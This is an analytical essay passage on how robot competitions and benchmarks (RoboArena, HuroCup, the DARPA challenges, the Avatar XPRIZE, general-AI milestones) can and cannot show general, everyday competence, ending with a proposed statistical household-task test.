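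To check its rankings, RoboArena also had evaluators run the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The average progress scores from all these runs provided a reference ranking. RoboArena's rankings were closer to this reference than those from a conventional test, which gave each policy 44 attempts at 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons, or 200 runs, were enough for a good ranking.

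The check favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking came from the same scenes and tasks as RoboArena's comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. The result is good evidence that a sample of paired comparisons can recover the ranking from a much larger set of runs, but weaker evidence that this ranking would hold in places the evaluators did not choose.

In RoboArena, unlike in a public contest, one loose cable or dropped object hardly affects the result. Developers can't tune a policy to a single announced course, and evaluators can't knowingly favour their own policies. The variety of tasks reveals strengths and weaknesses that one total would hide. For example, the strongest policy was good at picking up and placing objects but often lost or tied when it had to wipe or stir something.

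A contest like SubT has the advantage of giving every team the same test. In RoboArena, only the two policies being compared have to face the same scene, so it is hard to find out whether a change in camera angle or object position caused a failure. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled experiments for that. They haven't tested what would happen if evaluators deliberately gave false ratings, which is harder to do in front of an audience.

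RoboArena also tests less of the robot, because the policies run on remote servers and control a standard arm at a table. The results therefore provide no evidence about a team's hardware or its ability to recover from a breakdown. The preferences only compare policies with one another, so a policy could come first while failing most of its tasks. The progress scores help show when this happens, but a contest with a fixed task makes it more obvious when even the winner can't complete the task.

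## Whether competition success carries over to general and everyday competence

A robot that can reliably repeat its winning run may still be unable to do anything else. Organisers can test for wider ability by requiring one robot to enter many different events, but this doesn't settle whether the robot would be useful outside the arena. The best evidence on that comes from what happened after the contests and from tests in ordinary places.

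### One robot for eight events

The humanoid competition HuroCup began in June 2002 with five teams and a plan to play football. Anderson and colleagues explain that football turned out to be a poor test of humanoids. The floor was flat hardwood, so teams soon found efficient ways to walk and kick. The main remaining difficulty was locating the ball and the players, which researchers can study just as well with wheeled robots.

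The organisers therefore added other events, and by 2009 there were eight. A robot had to sprint three metres forwards and then backwards, get past obstacles, take a penalty kick, carry weights over uneven steps, lift a bar loaded with CDs, throw a table-tennis ball into a basket, walk 42.195 metres outdoors on one battery, and climb a wall. It had to do all this without human help, and the organisers added up its scores. The current *HuroCup Laws of the Game* (Baltes, 2025) forb ​id any change to the robot during the competition. Even a different battery counts as a change if its capacity differs by more than 5 per cent.

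This discourages hardware specialised for one event. A stronger arm motor would help a robot throw, but it would also add weight high on its body. In the weightlifting event, the robot walks 30 centimetres with the load held low and another 30 with the load above its head, so a top-heavy robot is at a disadvantage. Anderson and colleagues report that this is why teams have rarely tried stronger motors for throwing. In RoboCup's small-size league, where robots only play football, teams even developed special rubber mixtures for faster acceleration.

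Unlike extra hardware, extra programs add no weight to a robot, so a team that knows the eight events in advance can write a separate program for each and load them all onto the same robot. HuroCup is therefore good evidence that one body can do several jobs, but weaker evidence that the robot could take on a ninth event without a new program. Since 2025, the rules for one event, the Spartan race, have included "secret missions", which are a small step towards testing this.

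Anderson and colleagues seem too generous in saying that the eight events represent most of what people expect a humanoid to do. They name natural interaction with people as one of the main research problems for humanoids, but none of the events required it. The events also didn't require a robot to open a door, which is their own example of a movement it should be able to plan.

### Ways of combining scores

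Adding up scores doesn't necessarily reward breadth. Suppose a competition has eight events, each worth up to ten points. A specialist that earns ten points in four events and none in the other four gets 40, the same total as an all-rounder that earns five in every event.

Organisers could instead use the robot's lowest score or the geometric mean, which for eight scores is the eighth root of their product. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

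| Invented robot | Scores in eight events | Sum | Lowest score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Four 10s, four 0s | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All-rounder | Eight 5s | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Improved specialist | Four 10s, four 1s | 44 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Nearly perfect robot | Seven 10s, one 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The improved specialist beats the all-rounder on the sum but loses on both other measures. Another advantage of the geometric mean is that its ranking doesn't depend on how many points each event is worth. If the original specialist had won the sprint and organisers doubled the points for that event, the specialist would lead the all-rounder by 50 to 45 on the sum. Every robot's geometric mean would rise by the same proportion, so that ranking would not change.

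Both alternatives heavily penalise a robot for a single failure. The nearly perfect robot in the table gets the same result as one that never moved, even though a loose cable might have caused its single zero. Organisers using either measure would need to give each robot several attempts at each event. HuroCup already repeats its events on different days.

HuroCup ranks robots by total points and breaks ties in favor of the one that scored in more events. The all-rounder would therefore win the 40–40 tie, but the specialist would take the title with one more point in any event.

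The way HuroCup awards points probably matters more. The organisation rules in *HuroCup Laws of the Game* (Baltes, 2025) give ten points for first place in a round, eight for second, and then six, four, three, two and one. A robot that wins the sprint gains only two points on the runner-up, however large its margin. If one round counts in each of today's ten events, a robot that always comes second gets 80 points, and a specialist would have to win eight events to match it.

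However, a robot's points depend on its opponents. A robot that meets the minimum standard and beats a weak field gets ten points, but the same performance against better robots would earn fewer. A HuroCup total is a fair way to choose the most versatile robot of the year, but it doesn't show how versatile that robot is or whether it is better than last year's winner.

### Fifty-one events with separate winners

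The World Humanoid Robot Games cover many more kinds of work than HuroCup. 闫 describes races, simulated hotel and restaurant jobs, and a 2026 contest for robot hands whose eight tasks include picking up beans with tweezers, weighing powder and prying open bottle caps. But each event has its own winner, and each team brought roughly three robots.

The winning robots may between them be able to run, make beds and pick up beans, without any single winner being able to do all three. A hotel that wanted one robot to make beds, serve drinks and sort parcels would learn little from three champions that could each do only one of these jobs. Some events, such as the hotel contest, combine several jobs, so a high score there is evidence of a little breadth.

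People who do well in one athletic event are more likely than average to do well in others. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) compares intelligence with physical fitness. He expects people's results in sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws to be correlated, partly because something like lung capacity helps with many of them.

A robot that runs well can't be assumed to do other tasks well, because its builders may have worked only on running. Tiangong holds the 100-metre record, but its entry in the firefighting contest completed only one of three jobs. This is a single case. If organisers published each robot's results in every event it entered, anyone could calculate how strongly the abilities are correlated.

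The newest contest of this type opened in Ma'anshan, in eastern China, on 5 December 2026. According to People's Daily Online's *2026 Real-World Skills Challenge for Humanoid Robots and Embodied AI opens* (2026), it has over 100 teams and 13 events in areas from logistics to sport. Robots fold towels, insert memory sticks and play table tennis. If one robot did well in all 13 events, that would be much stronger evidence of general capability than a different robot winning each.

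### Why a long list of practised tasks is not enough

Even that robot would not convince Chollet. His argument starts from the way we judge people, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess. A person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, so we can infer the ability from the skill.
2. A machine can acquire the same skill in other ways. Its developers can build in their own knowledge of the task, or they can train it on so many examples that it has seen something like every situation before.
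3. Both methods can raise the score without making the machine any better at dealing with something new.
4. A high score on a known task is therefore not evidence of general ability, unless we also know how much knowledge and training went into it.
5. Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem if developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare the machine for each one.

Chollet illustrates the third step with a simple program that stores situations together with the right action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar one. With enough examples, this program could master any video game, but examples from one game would be useless in another.

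His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Local generalisation is handling new examples of a familiar task, such as HuroCup's penalty kick, in which the organisers place the ball at random. Broad generalisation is handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can go into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Wang's proposed milestone, a robot that can do most everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place,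 would be another example.

Chollet also argues that a test of generality has to be new to the developers as well as to the machine, which is a stricter standard than most contests apply. By that standard, the programmers of a DRC robot had done most of the generalising in the valve task months before the robot reached the valve.

Chollet's 2019 argument still applies, even though AI has changed greatly since then, because it is about what a score can show, however capable the machine is. Training on a very wide range of data may well produce a robot with broad abilities, but finding out would require testing it on tasks that neither the robot nor its developers had prepared for.

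The argument relies on Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion, expresses doubt that this efficiency is all there is to intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence. The disagreement makes little difference to someone buying a household robot, who needs to know how much work it will take to teach the robot a new job.

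Whether a robot's success carries over to other tasks doesn't matter to a buyer who needs only one job done. Chollet agrees that performance on a task is the right measure if that task, as specified, is all anyone wants from the machine. A factory that needs a robot only to insert the same type of memory stick ten thousand times a day can judge it by how well it does that.

### What followed the desert races

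The Grand Challenge is the best example of a contest that led to something useful. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team in 2005, later started Google's driverless car project, which became Waymo. Buntz (2025), in *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*, adds that former Carnegie Mellon researchers helped found two other driverless car companies, Cruise and Zoox. By June 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles without a driver, with or without passengers, and the company was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

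Mainly people, sensors and methods carried over from the race. Stanley, the winning car, had driven a marked desert route without traffic, and it could not have driven a taxi route in Phoenix. Its waypoints were accurate to 5 or 10 metres, whereas modern driverless cars use maps accurate to 5 or 10 centimetres. In 2007 DARPA held a third contest, the Urban Challenge, in which driverless cars had to handle traffic in a mock city. The races inspired Velodyne to develop a spinning laser scanner, which cost $75,000 and became the industry standard. Comparable sensors now cost a few hundred dollars.

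Testing also grew to 96 million miles, more than 700,000 times the length of the 2005 course. These miles are much better evidence of everyday competence than the race was, because passengers chose the destinations and other road users did as they liked. Waymo reports 79 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to set off an airbag than human drivers would have had. This is the company's own comparison, but crashes matter more to passengers than a finishing time in the desert.

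People who concluded in 2005 that driverless cars were coming were right, but the cars didn't carry passengers in large numbers for most of two decades. The contest was also a poor guide to how people would use the technology. The best-known result was a taxi service, whereas Congress had wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the races. Thrun has called the 2005 event "the birth moment of the modern self-driving car", but his team won it, so he may overstate its importance. Falling sensor prices, faster computers and Google's money also helped, and some of these would have come anyway.

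### The dispute over the DRC

The DRC did not lead so directly to working robots. Atkeson and colleagues judged none of the robots fit for a site like Fukushima, and several of their reasons would not be apparent from the scores:

- Their Atlas robot, made by Boston Dynamics, usually ran for hours or at most days before something failed. Its two electric forearms seldom worked at the same time.
- In a rehearsal without safety ropes, their team and IHMC skipped most of the tasks because they thought a fall would wreck their robots.
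- No two-legged robot that fell in the finals got up again.
- No robot held the stair rail or put a hand on a wall to steady itself, as people do without thinking.

The journalist Erik Sofge went further in Popular Science about a month after the finals and called the whole contest a failure. His main evidence was that the robots faced easier tasks than DARPA had announced. By his count, of the eight tasks in the 2012 plan, only opening a door had not become easier.

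| Earlier plan | 2015 finals |
|---|---|
| Get into a vehicle and drive it | Drive, after the team had put the robot in the vehicle |
| Find the right valve and close it | Turn the only valve on the course |
| Climb a ladder | Climb four stairs |
| Break through a concrete wall | Cut a small hole in a sheet of plasterboard |
| Get up after a fall | Get up, or accept help and lose ten minutes |

Sofge also complained that the winner took nearly 45 minutes to complete tasks that he thought his young daughter could do in ten. He doubted that such a slow and cautious robot could do anything useful in a real emergency.

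Brad Templeton, a consultant on driverless cars, disagreed in Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015). He conceded that people had made all the high-level decisions, but thought the trend mattered more than the falls. At the trials in December 2013, ropes had caught any robot that fell, and operators had done much more of the work. At the finals eighteen months later, the robots had no ropes and, once inside the building, only a poor connection to their operators. They were also faster. The trials had allowed up to 30 minutes for each of eight tasks, or four hours in all, while the finals allowed one hour in total.

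Sofge and Templeton were mostly answering different questions. Sofge's comparison shows that DARPA got less than it had hoped for, but an earlier plan for a harder test doesn't make a robot any less capable. Sofge's conclusion was right for a disaster service deciding whether to buy a robot in 2015, and Templeton did not claim otherwise.

Templeton gives good evidence of progress, but part of the improvement may be due to easier tasks. The 2013 trials included a ladder, for example, and the finals did not. Templeton reports that the debris in the finals was so light that heavy robots pushed through it, and that the winning team complained because it had prepared for something harder. To measure the trend properly, DARPA would have had to repeat some of the 2013 tasks unchanged.

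Both Sofge and Atkeson's group wanted more contests of the same kind. Sofge noted that the first Grand Challenge had also looked like a disaster, and proposed a second DRC in which every robot would have to fall over and get up. Atkeson and colleagues expected "dramatic improvements" if DARPA held follow-on contests. DARPA never held a second DRC, and its next big robot contest, SubT, did not require robots to use tools, so nobody knows whether the prediction was right.

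Driverless cars had advantages besides extra contests. They were built on ordinary cars, which were already reliable, while DRC teams had to keep fragile prototypes running. Companies can also test cars on public roads every day and eventually charge for rides. Disasters are rare, so few customers would pay for a response robot they might not use for years. Atkeson and colleagues wondered whether reliable robots would need "orders of magnitude more testing" in varied places, as cars do, and noted that this would be expensive.

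### Three kitchens in Nancy

In *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (2026), Serra, Azevedo and colleagues report on a more direct test of transfer, an event they helped to organise in Nancy, France, in November 2024. Fifteen institutions brought robots for industrial, household or outdoor tasks, and the scoring encouraged them to use one another's work.

Before the event, teams uploaded 90 modules of software, data or hardware. Completing a step of a task with another team's module earned ten times the normal points, with three quarters going to the team that used the module and one quarter to its developer.

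Even with such a large bonus, teams rarely reused the software that controls a robot's movements, because it depends on the motors and joints of a particular machine. They readily reused maps, models of furniture, object recognition and speech software. Serra and colleagues point out that the bonus was the same for every module, so teams had good reason to choose the easiest. They also relied on teams to declare honestly what they had used. The results are still fairly good evidence that a robot's ability to recognise a cup is easier to transfer to another robot than its ability to pick one up.

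The household league also tested whether a robot could work in a different kitchen. Each team chose the one of three kitchens in which it felt most confident. In the first task, the robot fetched and delivered an object within that kitchen. In the second, it delivered the object to a kitchen that the referees picked at random, and in the third, the referees picked both kitchens. The robot was told which object to fetch only when the run began.

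Robots had trouble with cabinets, drawers and dishwashers even in the kitchen their teams preferred, and more trouble in the others. They could generally move around and understand spoken commands. They succeeded less often when an object was unfamiliar, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, and several teams resorted to remote control or human help.

The later tasks were also longer, so the change of kitchen can't account for the whole difference. A real customer's kitchen would probably have been harder, because these kitchens all stood at the same event, the sets of possible commands and locations were public, and teams had shared digital models of them.

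In the industrial league, robots worked on an electronic board that the referees placed at random on a table. They did well at probing a circuit and wrapping a cable, but the referees noted that teams could use the board beforehand and might have tailored their solutions to it. The random placement tested whether robots could handle the same board in a new position. Testing anything broader would have required a different board.

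### From the laboratory to the park

Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) followed three commercial robots from controlled tests into public places between 2023 and 2025. One of the colleagues, Sven Behnke, had called well-designed competitions ideal benchmarks in 2006. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, the team now argues that competitions give limited guidance for such robots because all participants do the same task in a structured setting.

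Each robot had one day of tests in controlled conditions and one in public. A panel of roboticists, psychologists, safety experts and economists watched and scored them.

| Robot and job | Controlled test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper, recommending books | 35.7% of the points for a good conversation | 43.18%, in a library in Duisburg |
| Angsa, collecting small litter | Missed seven items in each of two runs on artificial grass | Collected 16 of 23 items on a lawn and 15 of 15 on gravel, in Munich |
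| Adlatus, sweeping an underpass | Removed 9 of 10 pieces of paper and all 10 coffee spills | Removed paper and broken glass but spread the coffee, at Ulm station |

Each percentage comes from a single conversation, so Pepper's better result in the library than in the laboratory means almost nothing. In the library, Pepper often misunderstood the visitor and got stuck, and noise and an unstable network made this worse. It gave information about the book the visitor wanted but could not say where the book was.

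The litter robot's results show that real-world settings are not always harder than staged ones. On the lawn it missed items because it steered around people and because some bottle caps were stuck in the grass. On gravel, where the caps lay on the surface and nobody got in the way, it collected everything. The sweeping robot cleaned about 14 square metres a minute in both tests, but its ability to remove coffee did not carry over to the public underpass, which measuring only the area covered would not have shown.

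These samples are far too small to establish how much performance the robots lost, and Memmesheimer and colleagues did not record which software versions they tested. The study is valuable for the specific failures it found, several of which a contest might never have revealed. In a safety test, the litter robot's camera failed to detect a thin chrome pipe standing in for the leg of a charcoal grill. Under remote control, the robot also drove faster than it did by itself and hit a measuring device harder than the safety experts considered acceptable.

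The safety experts had to make some of the test objects, including models of a standing and a squatting five-year-old, because the existing ones represented adults. Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that good results elsewhere must never make up for poor safety, as they could if points were simply added up.

### Medals, orders and evidence of commercial value

Officials in Beijing are more confident that results in the arena carry over. Liu Weiliang said that performance on the field was evidence of commercial viability, and called every completed task "a trial run in a real-world scenario". He had some grounds for this, since the organisers asked potential users what they needed before designing the 2026 events, and one contest copied the work of supermarket staff who restock shelves at night. A robot that can do this task in the arena is at least doing work that a shop would pay for.

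Wang Xingxing warned that success rates can fall sharply in new conditions, and called robots' limited ability to generalise the biggest bottleneck in the humanoid industry. If he is right, a supermarket with different shelves or packaging could not rely on the arena result in the way Liu suggests, and would have to run its own trial.

Wang gave no figures for the drop, but his statement is credible because he sells humanoids and was describing a weakness of his own industry. It also fits what happened in Nancy, where robots struggled more outside their chosen kitchen, and the CALVIN results, where moving a few blocks lowered the scores. Liu may be right about a customer whose premises closely resemble the arena, but few customers can expect such a close match.

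Records of robots at work could show whether competition success carries over. For each robot that won an event and then went into service, a buyer would want to know how many hours it worked, what share of its jobs it completed and how often a person had to step in. Waymo publishes roughly this kind of data for its cars. In the statements that 闫 reports, neither Liu nor his superior, Jiang Guangzhi, gave such figures for the robots that competed in 2025.

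During its 41 minutes on the lawn in Munich, the litter robot logged 219 collected items, but the panel credited it with 16. The log included litter that was already in the park and some rotten leaves the robot had mistaken for cigarette butts. The log gives a rough idea of the workload, but only the panel's count shows how much the robot left behind, because the panel knew how many items it had put there.

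Jiang hopes that robots will "turn medals into orders", and sales would be some evidence that customers find the robots useful. But a company may buy one robot to try it out or to attract visitors, so repeat orders would be stronger evidence than first ones. Some orders, such as those promised to the winner of the Beijing half marathon, would show only that the robot had won the race.

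## What a benchmark's designers must fix in advance

Organisers could have prevented many disputes about past results by writing down before the competition what a good score would prove and how they would measure it. Research papers have a similar problem. Corke, Dayoub and colleagues (2020), in *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?*, complain that roboticists can report "my robot worked" without saying how many times or under what conditions.

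Ten decisions largely determine what a score can prove. For each, the table gives a past result that people would have interpreted differently if the organisers had decided in advance or chosen another option.

| Decision | What to write down | Past result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence that a good score should support | If Amazon had ranked its two aims in 2015, grasping research and warehouse work, we would know whether suction cups solved the problem or avoided it. |
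| Range | Which tasks, places and objects count, and how organisers draw from them | X-VLA's score of 4.17 on CALVIN would have counted as a result for one set of block positions. |
| Disclosure | What teams learn, and when | Cartman's success with "unseen" items would have read as success with items its team had held for 45 minutes. |
| Freeze | When teams must stop changing hardware and software | Overnight gains of two tasks at the Avatar final would have pointed to luck or better operators, not to repairs. |
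| Human role | What people may do during a run, and what each intervention costs | Readers would know whether 50:26 in the Beijing half marathon should have included a penalty for help after a fall. |
| Scoring | How organisers award points, break ties and combine tasks | If DARPA had let the tie in SubT stand, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 would have been joint winners. |
| Runs | How many, and which ones count | Twenty runs would have shown whether CHIMP's bad day was an accident. |
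| Human baseline | How well a person does under the same conditions | NimbRo's winning time of 5:50 would have looked slow. |
| Scorer | Who judges success, and on what evidence | If referees in Nancy had checked which shared modules teams used, the findings on reuse would be firmer. |
| Publication | Which results organisers release, failures included | With the outcome of every trial, readers could tell which of LIBERO's records were real improvements. |

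The human baseline is easy to obtain, but organisers often leave it out. Hauser and colleagues estimate that a person could have walked the Avatar course and done its ten tasks in one or two minutes. NimbRo's robot took three to six times as long, but without a baseline its average of 35 seconds per task sounds close to human speed. The human time is only an estimate because nobody timed a person on the course.

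The Avatar organisers set a good precedent for freezing designs. Six semifinal teams could not travel to Miami in September 2021, so judges visited their labs the following spring. The organisers told these teams to leave their designs as they had been in September, so that they would not gain half a year of extra development. A rule like this is hard to enforce on trust alone, especially if a robot's software runs on a remote server that its makers can update at any time. Organisers can make cheating harder by collecting a copy of the software before they draw the tasks.

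Behnke wanted winning teams to publish a detailed technical description so that others could build on their work. But anyone judging a claim of capability needs the outcome of each run more than a technical description. Jiang and colleagues found that average scores often can't show whether one policy is better than another. Listing the individual outcomes would fix this and would take almost no extra work.

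### How the Avatar XPRIZE's goal moved

In March 2018, the Avatar organisers announced that the winning robot would let "an untrained operator" complete a varied series of tasks in a place "at least 100 km away". Their final definition instead allowed a "real and/or Simulated Distance", and its ultimate goal was for the operator to feel truly present where the robot was. The organisers also allowed up to an hour of training.

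It is easy to check whether an operator has had training and is 100 kilometres away. A feeling of presence is much harder to check, so the organisers had to rely on judges' ratings. The operator and the robot were 300 metres apart in the semifinals and in the same building in the final. NimbRo's victory is therefore good evidence that a briefly trained person can work through a robot in the same building. No team attempted the 100 kilometres in the 2018 announcement, so someone who remembered only that announcement would overestimate what NimbRo achieved.

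The organisers dropped the distance because, they argued, 100 kilometres adds very little delay compared with WiFi and high-definition video. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip would have taken roughly one millisecond longer, which no operator would notice. The argument is weaker on reliability. XPRIZE built and controlled the network for the contest, whereas a connection between two cities passes through equipment that neither the team nor the organisers control. Even on the contest's own network, WiFi trouble delayed the warm-up runs by many hours.

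The target then changed again, this time away from presence. The new definition put presence first, but the final mostly tested driving and handling objects, and the organisers cut the number of questions about the judges' impressions from 20 to five because the semifinal questions no longer separated the teams.

Hauser and colleagues report that teams and outside observers complained that the goal kept changing. The final included very little social contact, so teams had no reason to develop whole-body touch sensing, which could matter a great deal to someone visiting a relative through a robot. The organisers had also dropped temperature, airflow and smell, which they had mentioned early on. Critics had called the proposed tasks too easy in 2018, and the tasks in the final were easier still.

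A team that had followed the definition literally and worked on presence had five months to learn to use a drill well. This probably contributed to the large rank changes between the semifinals and the final. It also makes the winning score of 15 points weak evidence of progress towards the organisers' published goal.

### When to change the rules

Organisers can't foresee every problem, and some of the changes to the Avatar competition were clear improvements. During the semifinals, the organisers found that judges interpreted the five-step rating scale differently, so they reduced it to three steps. They also noticed that judges who operated more robots gave more consistent scores, and used fewer, more experienced judges in the final. If they had kept the 2018 rules, nearly every team in the final would have received the same marks for conversation.

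Behnke argues more generally for changing tasks over time. As robots improve, a fixed task becomes too easy to show which robots are better, so organisers have to make it harder, but not so hard that nobody enters. RoboCup does this by bringing its rules closer to those of human football.

In *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)*, Pippine, Strauss and colleagues (2017), who ran the competition, advise organisers to lock in the rules several months before the event, "even if imperfect", and warn that small changes can have unintended consequences. They also describe the temptation to make an event look more successful by adjusting the difficulty so that more teams finish. Their advice comes from experience, without data to support it, but it is frank, since critics had accused the DRC of adjusting the difficulty for that reason.

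Jim Pippine later helped to organise the Avatar XPRIZE, and its final more or less followed his advice on timing, giving teams the tasks five months ahead. But the aim had changed as well as the rules. The organisers could have avoided much of the resulting confusion by treating the semifinals as the competition's result on presence and the final as a separate test of remote work, with its own title and claim.

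Organisers of a recurring contest can change the rules between editions and keep them fixed during each one. If they number each version and keep a few tasks unchanged, they can still measure progress from year to year. A trial event that doesn't count towards the result would reveal many of the faults the Avatar organisers discovered in the semifinals.

### Three physical milestones for general AI

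Some people have proposed physical tasks as milestones toward general AI, a machine that can do most of what people can do. These proposals are much shorter than a competition's rule book and leave out most of the ten decisions.

The oldest in this group is RoboCup's goal of beating the World Cup winners by 2050. AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) reports that the RoboCup Federation has announced changes to its leagues to bring the goal closer. RoboCup's website calls the goal a "landmark project", meaning that success would be a major achievement for the field even though a football robot would have little social or economic effect by itself. A football match could support this modest claim.

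The difficulty is deciding what counts as football. Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The human in the loop* that FIFA's rules don't limit the size or shape of the players. A "robot" as big as the goal could stand in it and never concede, and another could fire the ball from a cannon, but neither would impress anyone. They also ask whether it is still football if one program controls all the players, or if one player runs twice as fast as the rest.

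Rossi and colleagues considered such questions rather futuristic in 2024, when they gave the top speed of the fastest motor-driven humanoid as 9 kilometres an hour. The robot 100-metre record of August 2026 averaged almost 42. A speed limit is now a practical matter, because without one the robots might win by outrunning their opponents. Rossi and colleagues describe a 2010 proposal that would limit speed, strength and precision and allow robots to communicate only by sounds that people can hear. With these limits, a win would be much better evidence of skill at football, but one match would still be a small sample, because weaker teams regularly win.

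The coffee test is closer to general capability. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once said that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* lists a short version that takes place in "an average American home". A fuller one appears in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account of a workshop on how to measure progress towards general AI:

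1. The robot starts at the door of a typical home. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots.
2. The robot knocks or rings, explains itself and goes in when invited.
3. It finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room.
4. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

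This version fixes more conditions in advance than most. It specifies an unfamiliar place and an independent householder. Its proposer also suggests a human baseline, guessing that a 10-year-old with a week's practice in various homes could make coffee in the vast majority of others. But it doesn't specify how many homes the robot must visit, how long it may take or who chooses the homes. It rules out physical help but doesn't address remote control by a person.

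The proposer also argued that nobody would program all these skills by hand just for coffee, because building a coffee machine into the robot would be cheaper. The only economical approach, on this argument, would be a robot that could learn any similar chore. That was plausible when robots relied on hand-written programs. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. Companies evidently will pay for practice at this task, so success at it is weaker evidence of general learning than the proposer expected. Organisers could restore much of the test's value by choosing the drink or dish at random after the team has handed over its robot.

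The third proposal is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*. As of early December 2026, about 1,900 forecasters put the arrival of general AI at 15 April 2030. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the question, under the same title, that also gives the full criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour conversation test, an exam in many subjects and a programming test. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions.

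One demonstration of the assembly is enough to pass the benchmark. At 95 per cent confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. Developers could also make many attempts and show only one that worked. A robot with a 5 per cent success rate has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

A long assembly is more informative than this suggests, because it contains many smaller tests. A robot that completed a 200-step kit without a mistake would very probably have a success rate above 98 per cent on steps of that kind. But the criteria don't limit practice on the same kit, and a robot that had rehearsed those 200 steps for a year might be unable to assemble a bookcase. A "confident credible statement" by the developers also meets the criteria, even without a demonstration.

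| Decision | RoboCup's 2050 goal | Coffee test (Foresight Institute) | Model car (Manifold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Football pitch | Typical home | Not stated |
| Practice on the task | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Human role | None | Householder may answer questions | None after the instructions |
| Runs | One match | Not stated | One demonstration |
| Human baseline | World Cup winners | A 10-year-old | "At least some humans" |
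| Who decides | Not stated for the robots' design | Householder, at least on taste | A demonstration, the developers, or the question's author and two experts |

### Which version of Wang's milestone?

Wang Xingxing's milestone, completing about 80 per cent of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place, is the most promising of these proposals because it includes both variety and a success rate, but it has changed several times. In August 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025), the milestone was a robot that could hand a bottle of water to a particular person in a crowd in an unfamiliar place. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) reports that by November it was completing about 80 per cent of assigned tasks.

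CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026) quotes a stricter-sounding version from April 2026, with 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of unfamiliar environments, but Asia Business Daily's *Unitree Chairman* (2026) attributes both versions to the same speech in August. In August Wang thought the milestone was two or three years away at best, but by October he expected it in one or two, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

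Wang's company sells humanoids, and its shares had risen by 460 per cent by August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*). It is fine to refine an idea in speeches, but a company in that position shouldn't also choose which version of the milestone people use to judge its robots.

A definition is already needed. Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and that the robot using it then succeeded 91 per cent of the time in real interiors it had not seen. That is well above 80 per cent, but whether it brings Wang's milestone closer depends on the tasks, because a robot that reliably finds a sofa has shown much less than one that can also cook, wash up and fold shirts.

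### A worked test of the 80 per cent claim

The employment test, proposed in 2005 by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, suggests how to define the tasks. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his idea of measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson took his sample of jobs from an existing employment list, so no robot maker had chosen them. An independent group could do something similar for chores:

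1. The group states the claim: in homes it has never entered, the robot completes more than 80 per cent of everyday household tasks without human help.
2. It asks 1,000 households to record their chores for a week. It sorts the chores into ten categories, such as cooking and laundry, and writes 50 tasks for each.
3. A year before the test, it publishes the categories and a few sample tasks, which it won't use. The other tasks stay secret.
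4. The makers hand over the robot and a copy of its software. Nobody may change either until the test is over, though staff may replace a broken part with an identical one.
5. Only then does the group draw 100 homes from a list of volunteers in several cities. It gives each home one task, ten from each category.
6. The resident gives the instruction by voice or in writing and may answer questions. If anyone touches the robot, steers it remotely or has to stop it for safety, the trial counts as a failure.
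7. On another day, a person who has never been in the home does the same task. The robot may take three times as long.
8. Two scorers with no link to the makers decide whether the robot has succeeded, using a description of the finished job that the group wrote beforehand. The group publishes all 100 outcomes with video.

Using a different home for every trial matters because the results of a hundred tasks in one flat would depend heavily on that flat. An awkward door handle could spoil half the results, and an unusually tidy kitchen could make the robot look more capable than it is.

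To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot's true success rate is above 80 per cent, a test needs at least 14 trials, and the robot must succeed in all of them. A robot whose true rate is exactly 80 per cent has a 0.8ⁿ chance of succeeding *n* times in a row, which is 5.5 per cent for 13 trials and 4.4 per cent for 14. A robot with a lower rate has an even smaller chance, so a robot at or below 80 per cent would succeed in all 14 trials less than one time in 20.

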